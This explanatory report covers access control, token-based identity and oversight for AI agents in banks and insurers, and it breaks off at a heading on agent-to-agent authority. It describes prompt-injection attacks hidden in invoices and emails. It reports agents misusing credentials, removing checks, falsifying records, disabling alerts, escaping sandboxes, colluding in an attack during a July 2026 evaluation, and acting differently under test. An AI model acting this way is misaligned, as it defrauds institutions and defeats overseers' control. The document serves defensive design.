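# Access, monitoring and accountability for AI agents in financial institutions

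## What do AI agents do in financial institutions, and what access do they need?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. The tools are other software, such as a search over customer records, a form that changes an address, or an interface that submits a payment. By late 2026, banks, brokers and insurers were using agents to investigate suspicious transactions, prepare insurance claims, answer clients and correct payments.

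An agent needs access to the institution's systems to do any of this, and financial institutions have long limited what their staff can access. A clerk who can look up an account often cannot change it, and one who prepares a large payment usually cannot send it. Access control for AI agents applies the same practices to software that works faster than a clerk and whose steps are not specified in advance. The subject includes how an agent proves its identity, what it may access, who checks and records its actions, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

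### Agents, scripts and chatbots

FINRA (2025), the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, defines AI agents in its annual oversight report as systems that complete tasks for a user, planning and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". It lists chatbots and other question-answering tools as a separate type of use. The difference matters for control because a chatbot's wrong answer does harm once somebody acts on it, while an agent may put an error directly into a customer's record.

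The contrast with a fixed script is clear at BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves assets for other financial firms. In *The making of a Frontier Firm*, Microsoft's profile of BNY, which is its customer, bank staff describe thousands of manual repairs a day to payments with missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields. The bank first tried software bots that followed a script through every screen, but its mixture of old and new systems kept breaking the scripts, and maintaining them added a lot of work.

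In spring 2025 BNY built an agent with one narrow task. It reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. A script would have needed a rule for each ambiguity. BNY reports that a validation that used to take five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%.

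FINRA's definition doesn't quite fit practice, because institutions often put fixed rules around the model. Goldman Sachs, for example, planned to pair its agents with rules systems and human oversight, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Companies also use the word "agent" for anything from a drafting aid to a program that sends money, so a risk manager can learn very little from the label alone. It is more useful to ask what the program can change before anyone else reviews the change.

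### Who runs the agent

BNY runs its payment agent itself. An institution that does this chooses the agent's login, tools and limits, and can withdraw all of them.

Banks can also use an agent run by a vendor. FIS, which supplies software to banks, sells one that investigates money-laundering alerts. It went on general sale to US banks in October 2026, and Amalgamated Bank, which helped design it, was then deploying it, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). FIS owns the agent and runs it in its own private cloud, using Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, so the bank has to give an outside program access to its records. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, at the consultancy Deloitte, warn that banks using outside agents often cannot see when the model changes or how the agent's memory works.

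Some customers also use their own agents to access their accounts. *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, describes customers who give their bank logins to AI assistants. The bank doesn't choose these assistants or set their limits, and may not know that customers are using them.

An agent's operator runs it, and its principal is the person or institution on whose behalf it acts. At BNY, the bank is both. When a British bank such as Starling offers customers an assistant that arranges their savings, the bank is the operator and the customer is the principal, so the bank has to control its software and also establish what the customer asked for.

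### What institutions had deployed by late 2026

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) gives the broadest count, from a survey of 352 financial firms taken between October 2025 and January 2026. About 52% had adopted agentic AI in some form, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. Adoption was higher among financial-technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). These figures are rough and may well overstate adoption at the time, because firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and more than a third had about 50 employees or fewer. They are also nearly a year old. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that all the major US banks deploy agents, in businesses including payments and wealth management.

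Adoption figures lump together an agent that drafts a memo and one that can alter an account. The named cases allow a finer sorting.

Many agents read records and make recommendations, so they need broad read access but almost no write access. The FIS agent compares an alert with the customer's type and past behaviour, assembles the evidence, links each statement to its source record and proposes a conclusion. An analyst must confirm each case before it closes. Amalgamated Bank expects the agent to cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%. BNY has a comparable agent for client inquiries. If a fund manager in Hong Kong asks why a transfer has not settled, the agent pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues the draft for a manager.

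Other agents, such as BNY's payment agent, prepare a change that a person then completes. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes another BNY agent that finds weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to repair them and asks a manager for approval. BNY calls its larger agents "digital employees". It had roughly 140 of them in April 2026, alongside some 220 AI systems in production, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026).

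Since July 2025, the insurer Allianz has used seven AI agents to handle Australian claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. One agent plans the work and another monitors data security. The others check the policy, confirm the weather, look for fraud, calculate the payout and write up the result for a member of staff. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* says that a person makes every payout decision. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but doesn't mention that a person also approves the payments.

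According to the same account, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no person involved. Allianz does not describe that system as an agent. Software extracts the fields from an invoice, models compare them with the policy, and uncertain cases go to staff. So a fairly fixed sequence may finish the job alone, while a more flexible group of agents has to stop and wait for a person. An institution can decide how freely a program chooses its steps separately from how much it may complete by itself.

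Agents that do move money mostly do so for retail customers, within narrow limits. Starling's assistant went live on 20 March 2026 for personal current account customers who opt in (The Next Web, 2026). In Starling Bank's example, a customer who wants £500 for a trip to Paris asks the assistant to set up automatic transfers into a "Space", a savings pot. The money stays with the same customer, so a mistake is mostly an inconvenience. Revolut's assistant sees only data the customer can already see and cannot take sensitive actions without the customer's biometric approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, according to Revolut's *Ask, and AIR makes it happen* (2026).

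Payments to outsiders are less advanced. On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. It ran through the bank's real payment systems, under controlled conditions and within preset limits. The Paypers' *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe agentic payment* described it as a pilot, not a commercial launch. A month later, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, said adoption was still at an early stage.

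Some of the best-known announcements concern plans. In February 2026, Goldman Sachs was in the early stages of building agents for trade accounting and client onboarding and expected to launch them "soon", as OODA Loop relayed in *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*. JPMorgan planned to introduce agents later in 2026 that work for hours without human intervention, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026). The bank's chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* that employees could already use an agent to "take action across the firm", but did not list the actions. Zack Anderson, the data chief of the bank's payments business, said in June 2026 that most agents in the industry work in the background of payment flows. In J.P. Morgan's published account,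 Anderson called the authorisation of high-value payments the clearest test of what an institution is willing to delegate.

When an institution's own agent handles money that could go to someone else's account, the agent usually prepares the transfer and a person releases it. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the institutions and their suppliers, who have good reason to emphasize the human's role at the end of the process.

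### The terms of access

A bank's systems use authentication to establish who a user is and authorisation to determine what that user may do. Authentication relies on a credential, which is a password, key, certificate or token that proves the user's identity. People have personal logins, while software traditionally has a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a person. BNY has moved partway towards treating its digital employees like people, giving each one login credentials, an entry in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

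Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs. FINRA lists it among the effective practices it has seen at brokerage firms, for both "human and non-human accounts". The rule is simple to apply to a script, because someone can read the script and list every system it will call. An agent chooses its steps while it works, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess what it will need. A generous guess makes the launch easier but leaves the agent with access that no task requires. BNY addressed this problem by keeping the task small.

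Privileged access is the ability to move money, change records or alter security settings. Even an agent that only corrects one line of an address has it, which is one reason banks have begun to treat agents somewhat like employees in sensitive posts.

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single identity can both prepare and release a sensitive transaction. In a payments office, one person enters the payee, the account number and the amount. A colleague with a different login checks the entry against the invoice and releases the payment. A fraudster would therefore need an accomplice, and the colleague can catch typing errors. This protection is lost if one program can use both logins or edit the list of people allowed to release payments.

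Release matters so much because a released payment can be hard to recover. The payment moves over a payment rail, a system that carries money between accounts, such as a card network or an instant-payment scheme. On an instant scheme, the money arrives within seconds, and the sending bank can usually only ask for it back.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can redirect an agent that was only supposed to read the invoice. Goss and colleagues list such crafted inputs among the ways an attacker could make a bank's agent take unauthorised actions.

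### An invented example: repairing returned supplier payments

The following case is invented but broadly resembles BNY's payment agent. Each week, some of a mid-sized bank's payments to its own suppliers come back because the account details are wrong. One is a payment of €18,400 to a cleaning company that has closed its account. A clerk used to search for the right details, correct the payment and pass it to a colleague. An agent now does the search and the correction. The bank is the principal. The head of supplier payments is the agent owner, the named employee who answers for the agent's purpose, permissions and conduct.

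The agent must read five systems:

| System | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Queue of returned payments | The payment, its amount and the reason for the return |
| Supplier register | The company's name, contact details and account on file |
| Invoice archive | The account number printed on recent invoices |
| Supplier mailbox | Messages announcing new bank details |
| Account-name check | Whether a name and an account number belong together |

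The agent needs to change only one field, the account number on the returned payment. It does not need to change the amount or the payee's name, or to write to the supplier register, where a wrong number would also misdirect every later payment to that company. After correcting the account number, it attaches its evidence and places the payment in a queue for release.

A payments officer, not the agent, should control the release of payments, using a separate login. The agent should have no access to that login, the list of officers or the limits on what each officer may approve.

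The mailbox is the weak spot because anyone can send a message to it. FINRA describes fraudsters who use hacked or faked email accounts to request transfers from a customer's account. People fell for forged messages long before there were agents. Suppose that a message in the cleaning company's name gives a new account number and tells any automated reader to treat the details as verified. If the agent obeys, a payment to the false account waits in the release queue with a tidy explanation from the agent. The €18,400 stays in the bank unless the officer releases it. The officer will catch the fraud if they call the company on the number in the supplier register, but will probably miss it if they read only the agent's note.

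## Why treat an agent as a privileged insider, and where does the comparison fail?

The payment-repair agent in the example above could direct the €18,400 towards a fraudster without breaking into anything, and the records would show an approved program doing an approved kind of work. Banks already have this problem with their staff. A privileged insider is someone, such as a payments clerk or a database administrator, who could cause harm by using privileged access they legitimately hold. Some security specialists argue that a bank should treat its agents as privileged insiders too.

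### How the argument runs

An agent with real permissions is like an insider in that the defences around the institution's network do little to stop it. Those defences mostly detect outsiders and known kinds of attack, while an insider's actions look like ordinary business. The training company QA made this point in a sponsored post for ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, and added that excessive permissions, poor oversight and a manipulated input are enough to cause harm, even without a motive.

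If an agent is comparable to a privileged insider, an institution has to ask what it could do with valid access, as insider programmes already do for staff. These programmes commonly distinguish between negligent insiders, who make mistakes, compromised insiders, whom an attacker has deceived or whose login an attacker has taken over, and malicious insiders, who intend harm. A Ponemon report attributed 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to compromised users and 27% to malice, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*. These figures describe people, and there is no reason to expect the same split among agents.

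Agents do make the mistakes of a negligent insider. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes an unnamed large financial firm that gave its security team an AI analyst. The agent had a vague instruction and broad access, and while investigating a phishing email it searched personnel and payroll data to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved the search, and the firm learned of it only from an audit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

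Prompt injection turns an agent into something close to a compromised insider. TechTarget reports that Rob Juncker of the email security company Mimecast told a conference about an email with white text on a white background. The hidden text contained instructions for any AI tool to search the user's inbox for financial information and send it to an outside address. An agent that obeyed would be in much the same position as the employee at the engineering group Arup who transferred $25 million to an attacker posing as the finance chief, because in both cases the attacker uses someone else's legitimate access.

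The malicious insider is a looser match. OpenAI uses other AI agents to search for ways its models might misbehave. These audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A bank would probably dismiss an employee who did any of this. But the employee would usually be stealing or covering something up, while the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks. A bank can watch its staff for warning signs such as debts, grievances and sudden resignations, but an agent has none of these.

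### The July 2026 incident

The largest documented case of agents choosing forbidden means comes from OpenAI's own testing. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

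The test's design accidentally gave many of the agents impossible tasks, but they still tried to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents joined the attack although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

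The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report marks any omission important to its conclusions.

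The clearest lesson for a bank is that an agent can recognize a limit and still cross it. An instruction that forbids an action is therefore weak protection if the agent's access permits it. The incident also matters for segregation of duties, which relies on accomplices being hard to recruit. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated without a bribe because they had similar tasks and were working toward the same result. A bank that lets one agent prepare payments and another release them should not assume that it has two independent checks.

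The incident is weak evidence of how payment agents would behave, because these agents had a hacking task and one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. But impossible tasks are common in offices too. If a supplier closes its account and never sends new details, for example, nobody can repair the returned payment. The agent then needs a permitted way to stop and report failure, and its owner shouldn't judge it only by how many payments it repairs.

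### What carries over from managing staff

Much of a bank's routine for managing privileged staff works for agents with small changes. The hiring check becomes a test before deployment, which can be more thorough because the bank can run an agent on thousands of old cases, whereas it can only interview an applicant. But an employee remains the same person after passing a background check, while a vendor can replace the model inside an agent, and Goss and colleagues at Deloitte warned that banks often cannot see when this happens. A bank should therefore treat a change of model as a new hire and test the agent again.

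The fixed roles used for human insiders become narrow permissions for agents. Patel recommends giving each agent a separate identity, a documented purpose and a named owner, and including it in the institution's normal reviews of privileged access. Reviews matter because pilot projects tend to start with broad access that nobody revisits. Patel describes a trial login that is still active six months later, when daily operations depend on it.

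Removing access on departure also applies to agents, but it needs a different trigger. TechTarget reports a case described by Juncker in which an employee gave a research agent their own login, and the agent copied the organisation's entire online document store to a cloud storage account. The IT department never disabled the login when the employee left, and the agent kept running until security tools detected an inhuman volume of automated requests. Employers have a routine for when a person leaves, but an agent has no leaving date, so somebody has to set an end date for its access or tie that access to a project or an owner.

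### What does not carry over

Deterrence works on staff because they have something to lose. A clerk who diverts a payment risks dismissal, prosecution and the end of a career in finance, and these risks restrain many people whom no technical control would stop. An agent has no salary or reputation of its own. Its developer can train it to respect limits, and a bank can shut it down, but the agent does not weigh either as a penalty the way a clerk would. A court cannot usefully fine an agent, so liability has to fall on a person or a company.

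Loyalty is harder to define, but institutions rely on it. Staff who care about their colleagues or customers sometimes refuse an improper instruction or report one. Training can give a model habits that look similar, but a bank has little way of knowing how far those habits extend.

An investigator also cannot rely on questioning the agent afterwards. The ISACA post notes that employees can explain their actions. Agents produce explanations too, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined how good these are in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They studied Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had targeted real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In simulated repeats of the test, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid grounds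 for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

An agent works faster than an employee, so its mistakes can affect more payments before somebody notices. At the speeds BNY reports for address checks, an employee gets through at most 12 payments an hour and the bank's agent at least 120. After four hours, a misunderstanding would have affected up to 48 payments if the employee made it, and 480 or more if a single copy of the agent did.

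An institution can run many copies of an agent, all with the same flaws. Ten copies are likely to misread an ambiguous address in much the same way, whereas ten clerks would misread it in different ways and some would ask a colleague. For the same reason, a second copy of the same model is poorly suited to reviewing the first one's work. A hidden instruction that redirects one copy will probably redirect others too, while a forged email has to fool each employee separately. Tests of prompt injection can measure how often such attacks succeed, but any agent that reads incoming invoices is exposed to them because outsiders write the text.

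### How often models reach for access they were not given

Anthropic tests this directly. It places a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach, and deliberately weakens the barriers. For Claude Mythos 5.2 it ran more than 1,800 scenarios, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. The test counts the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these results:

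| Claude model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves and to some business customers through a security product. But it shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, so the result is somewhat relevant to what a bank might buy.

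The large fall from 39% to 3.1% is reasonable evidence that newer models reach past a weak barrier less often in this kind of test. It doesn't show how often agents misuse access at work, because Anthropic chose scenarios that tempt a model to go past its barriers and barriers that allow it to. For example, a bank whose agent repairs 10,000 payments a month can't multiply by 3.1% to predict 310 improper uses of access, because the agent can make most repairs with the access it already has.

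The bank's true rate could be far lower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and says they were aimed at completing the user's task. The same model scored 21% in the sandbox. The first figure counts completions, which are single responses, and the second counts whole tasks, but the gap gives some idea of how much the setting matters. The bank's rate could also be higher than 3.1%, because the sandbox test was not designed to reproduce the forged invoices or months of unattended running that an agent could face at a bank.

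AISI's researchers got a very different number for Mythos 5.2 when they asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program checked their actions. Mythos 5.2, in a pre-release version without its safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time in the most weakly protected sandbox, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That comes to about 16% of all runs. This test mainly measures what the model can do when asked, while Anthropic's measures how often the model takes such a step to get a task done. Both matter to a bank, because an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection is in effect asking the model to take such a step.

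### What tests before deployment can establish

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This does not show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. But testers saw very few runs in which it did not consider the possibility, and those runs would look most like ordinary work.

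One worry is that a model behaves well when it suspects a test and worse afterwards. A LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), provides some evidence for this. Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut and took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one such task, and the post describes its findings as very tentative.

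By contrast, OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more willing to do harm. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and without the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned that the people were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error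 had connected them to the internet.

So test awareness adds error in an unknown direction, which makes it hard to correct for. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, even though the company's audit found that it shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that such awareness could weaken tests as evidence of how a model will behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

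Testing is still useful. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a bank can use tests to choose between models and find faults. But it shouldn't treat a pass as clearance for privileged access. OpenAI also notes that models notice synthetic data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and a bank's test system is likely to contain both because it is full of invented customers and simulated tools. One partial remedy is a probation period in which the agent works on live cases but can only make proposals. Staff compare these with their own decisions before the bank lets the agent change anything.

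### The agent as untrusted software

The rival view treats an agent as a program that might attempt anything its access allows, rather than as a member of staff. The test is whether the systems around the agent would contain it. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Security specialists apply a similar principle, called zero trust, to whole networks. A system checks every request on its merits, even from a known user inside the building, and its designers assume that an attacker has already taken over some account.

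This view has the advantage that it doesn't depend on predicting an agent's conduct, which test awareness makes difficult. It also depends less on watching the agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Treating the agent as software can't prevent all harm, because an agent must be able to do some harm to be useful. A barrier can stop the payment agent from editing the supplier register, but not from putting a wrong account number into the field it exists to correct. This approach also doesn't settle who decides what the agent is for, who notices when its work gets worse and who switches it off, whereas insider programmes do.

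The two views agree on a good deal, including least privilege and separate identities. They part on the following points:

| Question | Agent as privileged insider | Agent as untrusted software |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the damage? | A defined role, supervision and regular access reviews | Barriers outside the agent that hold whatever it attempts |
| What does a clean record earn? | Wider permissions, in stages | No wider permissions unless the barriers also cover the new risk |
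| How much weight does the agent's explanation get? | Some, as a colleague's would | None until another system or a person confirms it |
| What does the bank watch for? | Departures from the agent's usual behaviour | Any request outside a fixed list |

The disagreement matters most when a bank decides how much weight to give a clean record. A manager reasonably gives more authority to a clerk who has made no serious mistakes in five years. An agent's five good months may show only that no attacker has yet sent it a message that works, and a new model can make even that evidence out of date. The software view is more convincing here, because a bank can set an agent's access but can only estimate its reliability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which names financial services among the high-stakes settings for agents, says that potential harm grows with an agent's access.

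A sensible bank would use the software view to set the agent's permissions and the insider view to assign people to oversee it. In the supplier example, the head of supplier payments would review the agent's access and investigate if it suddenly started changing far more account numbers than usual. However good the agent's record, the release process would treat every new account number as though a fraudster had typed it.

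## How does an agent get its own identity and limited credentials?

A bank can limit what an agent does only if its systems can tell the agent apart from other users. The agent therefore needs its own identity, which starts with an entry in a register, and credentials that refer to that entry. Ideally, those credentials permit little and expire soon.

### From registration to removal

ABT Labs, a research site on agent governance, says a register entry should include a unique identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, the permitted systems and types of action, and a status such as active or suspended. For the payment-repair agent, the entry would name the head of supplier payments as owner and list the five systems it reads and the one field it may change. To enforce the register, ABT Labs adds a rule that an agent without an entry gets no credentials.

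Without such a rule, a bank can easily lose count of its agents. Creating one can take less than a minute, according to PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, and a developer can do it inside a business application without involving the central identity management system, so the bank ends up with an agent that has access but no owner.

The bank's regular access reviews should include permissions that the agent has never used, because an attacker could use them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, similarly argues that evaluators testing an agent should examine the unauthorised effects its access still makes possible, as well as what the agent did.

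If the payment-repair agent moves from supplier payments to salaries, the bank should withdraw its old permissions when it issues the new ones. When the bank retires the agent, it has to close its entry and remove its accounts from every system. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest a standard called SCIM for this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SCIM lets a central system create, update and remove accounts in all the systems connected to it.

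Logins shared by several agents or people undermine each of these steps, and so do long-lived keys. A long-lived key is a string of characters that a program sends with every request, and it works until somebody cancels it, which may take years.

| Step | Problem with a shared login | Problem with a long-lived key |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | One login stands for several agents, so no single owner answers for it | Anyone with a copy can act as the agent without registering |
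| Issue | A new agent gets everything the login already reaches | The key works for whoever holds it |
| Review | The log can't show which agent used a permission, so removing one is risky | The reviewer sees the official holder but not the copies |
| Change of role | Narrowing the access may break another user's work | The old permissions last until somebody replaces the key |
| Removal | Disabling the login stops everyone who uses it | Copies in other programs keep working until somebody cancels the key |

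People still commonly give agents their own work passwords or leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, because these are the quickest ways to get an agent running. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes both practices and notes that they are decades-old problems in identity management. Agents make these problems worse because they may find a forgotten key and use it.

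### Whose name goes on the credential

An agent with its own identity may still act for somebody else. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the business, such as sorting all customers' support tickets, should work under its own identity alone. When an agent does a task for one person, he says, each request should carry both the agent's identity and that person's, and the agent should be allowed to do only what both have permission to do.

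An agent acting by delegation works for a principal under its own identity, so both appear in the record. If it instead impersonates the principal, it uses the principal's identity and only the principal appears. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account is impersonating the employee, often with access to everything the employee can reach. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, argues that delegation should replace impersonation because impersonation leaves gaps in accountability.

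Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user also prevents it from gaining power by working for a senior person. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* calls this permission intersection. Suppose a payments clerk may read all payments, correct returned ones and edit the supplier register, while the agent may only read and correct returned payments. When the agent acts for the clerk, it still can't edit the register. But the method depends on the agent's own permissions being narrow. If the bank registers the agent with access to everything, the agent can do whatever the clerk may do.

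Some officials would keep an agent's permissions further apart from its user's. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026).

### From running software to an access token

Before a bank's systems issue a token, they must verify which program is requesting it. A stored password is weak proof, because anyone who finds it can impersonate the program. Workload identity instead relies on facts about the running program. SPIFFE is a standard for these identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE checks, for example, which machine a program runs on and which software package it started from. If these details match a registered entry, SPIRE gives the program a signed identity document that soon expires.

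Uber, the ride-hailing company, runs a system of this kind for its internal agents, which Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026), in *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*, describe. A summary by the software company ZenML sets out the steps:

1. The program that hosts the agent gets its identity document from SPIRE. This vouches for the computing environment but doesn't yet identify the agent.
2. The program sends the document to a central token service, along with the agent's details, any token that came with the incoming request, and the name of the system the agent wants to call.
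3. The token service issues a new token for that call. Nothing else at Uber may issue tokens for agents.

Issuing a new token for every call adds little delay. AppSec Adventures' *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents (Uber Engineering Blog)* (2026) reports that thousands of agents use the system and that 99% of requests take less than 40 milliseconds. Even over several calls, the delay would barely lengthen a 30-second payment repair.

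None of this establishes how the agent will behave. Its identity document stays the same after the agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction, and may also stay the same when a vendor replaces the hosted model that the agent calls. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary key proves possession of the key, but not who operates the agent or whether anyone has altered its code. The paper's prototype adds a biometric check of the owner and a cryptographic proof of which program ran. This would help against a substituted program, but the intended program can still make a bad decision.

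The token usually follows OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another with limited rights and without the user's password. An access token is a credential that is usually short-lived. Its scope lists the permitted actions and data, its audience is the system that should accept it, and its expiry is when it stops working.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension of OAuth that lets a program exchange one token for another. The program can submit a subject token, which represents the person it works for, and an actor token, which represents the program itself. The identity company Ping Identity has demonstrated that the identity document from SPIRE can serve as the actor token. For delegation, the server issues a new token with the person in the subject field and the agent in a separate actor field.

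The same standard also permits impersonation, in which the server leaves out the actor field. The resulting token is indistinguishable from one the person obtained directly, as the online demonstration Token Protocol Explorer illustrates. A bank therefore has to look at an actual token to find out whether its agents will appear in the records, even if the vendor has assured it that the product supports token exchange.

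### The payment-repair agent's token

Suppose a payments clerk assigns the returned payment of €18,400 to the agent at 10:00. The agent still works for the bank, but the clerk started this repair, so the token lists the clerk as its subject.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The bank's token service | Who vouches for the token |
| Subject (`sub`) | The payments clerk | For whom the agent is acting |
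| Actor (`act`) | The payment-repair agent | Who is making the request |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read a payment, propose an amendment | What the agent may do |
| Audience (`aud`) | The returned-payments system | Where the token works |
| Issued (`iat`) | 10:00 | When its validity starts |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:10 | When its validity ends |

The token service signs these fields together, so nobody can alter one without invalidating the signature. The token limits the agent only if the returned-payments system checks it and refuses any request that goes beyond what it allows.

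If the system does this, the agent can't use the token to release the payment, because the scope doesn't include release. It also can't edit the supplier register with it, because the token's audience is a different system. For the same reason, the agent needs four more tokens, all read-only, for the other systems it consults. A thief who finds the token in a log at 10:15 can't use it.

Naming the clerk also helps with segregation of duties. If the record showed only a service account, a clerk with release rights could start a repair and then release the payment without the system detecting it. When the subject field names the clerk, the system can require a different person to release the payment. But if the agent picked cases from the queue itself, the repair would be a job for the business under Thakker's test. The token should then name the agent as subject, because a clerk who had no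 part in the repair shouldn't appear to have asked for it.

The agent could still misuse the token. The token's scope lets it read any payment in the system, although the agent needs only one. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can narrow this to a single action on a single record, such as proposing an amendment to this payment. The token also expires after ten minutes, but it doesn't limit how many amendments the agent can propose in that time. At the speed BNY reports for its address checks, the agent could propose at least 20, so the bank needs a separate limit on their number.

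A thief who copied the token at 10:02 would have eight minutes to use it. NIST recommends tying a token to the program that requested it, for example with a method called DPoP, in which the program signs each request with a private key that it never sends. A copied token is useless without that key. Thakker also warns about refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. If a refresh token is stored next to the agent, an attacker who steals it may be able to keep getting new access tokens despite the ten-minute limit.

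The most serious misuse doesn't require stealing a token. If the agent acts on the forged email in the cleaning company's name, it will propose the fraudster's account number with a valid token, and the clerk, agent, system and time will all be correct. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies describes a more damaging version, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log. The token shows only that the agent may propose an amendment, so somebody else has to verify that the account belongs to the cleaning company.

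### Authority passed from agent to agent

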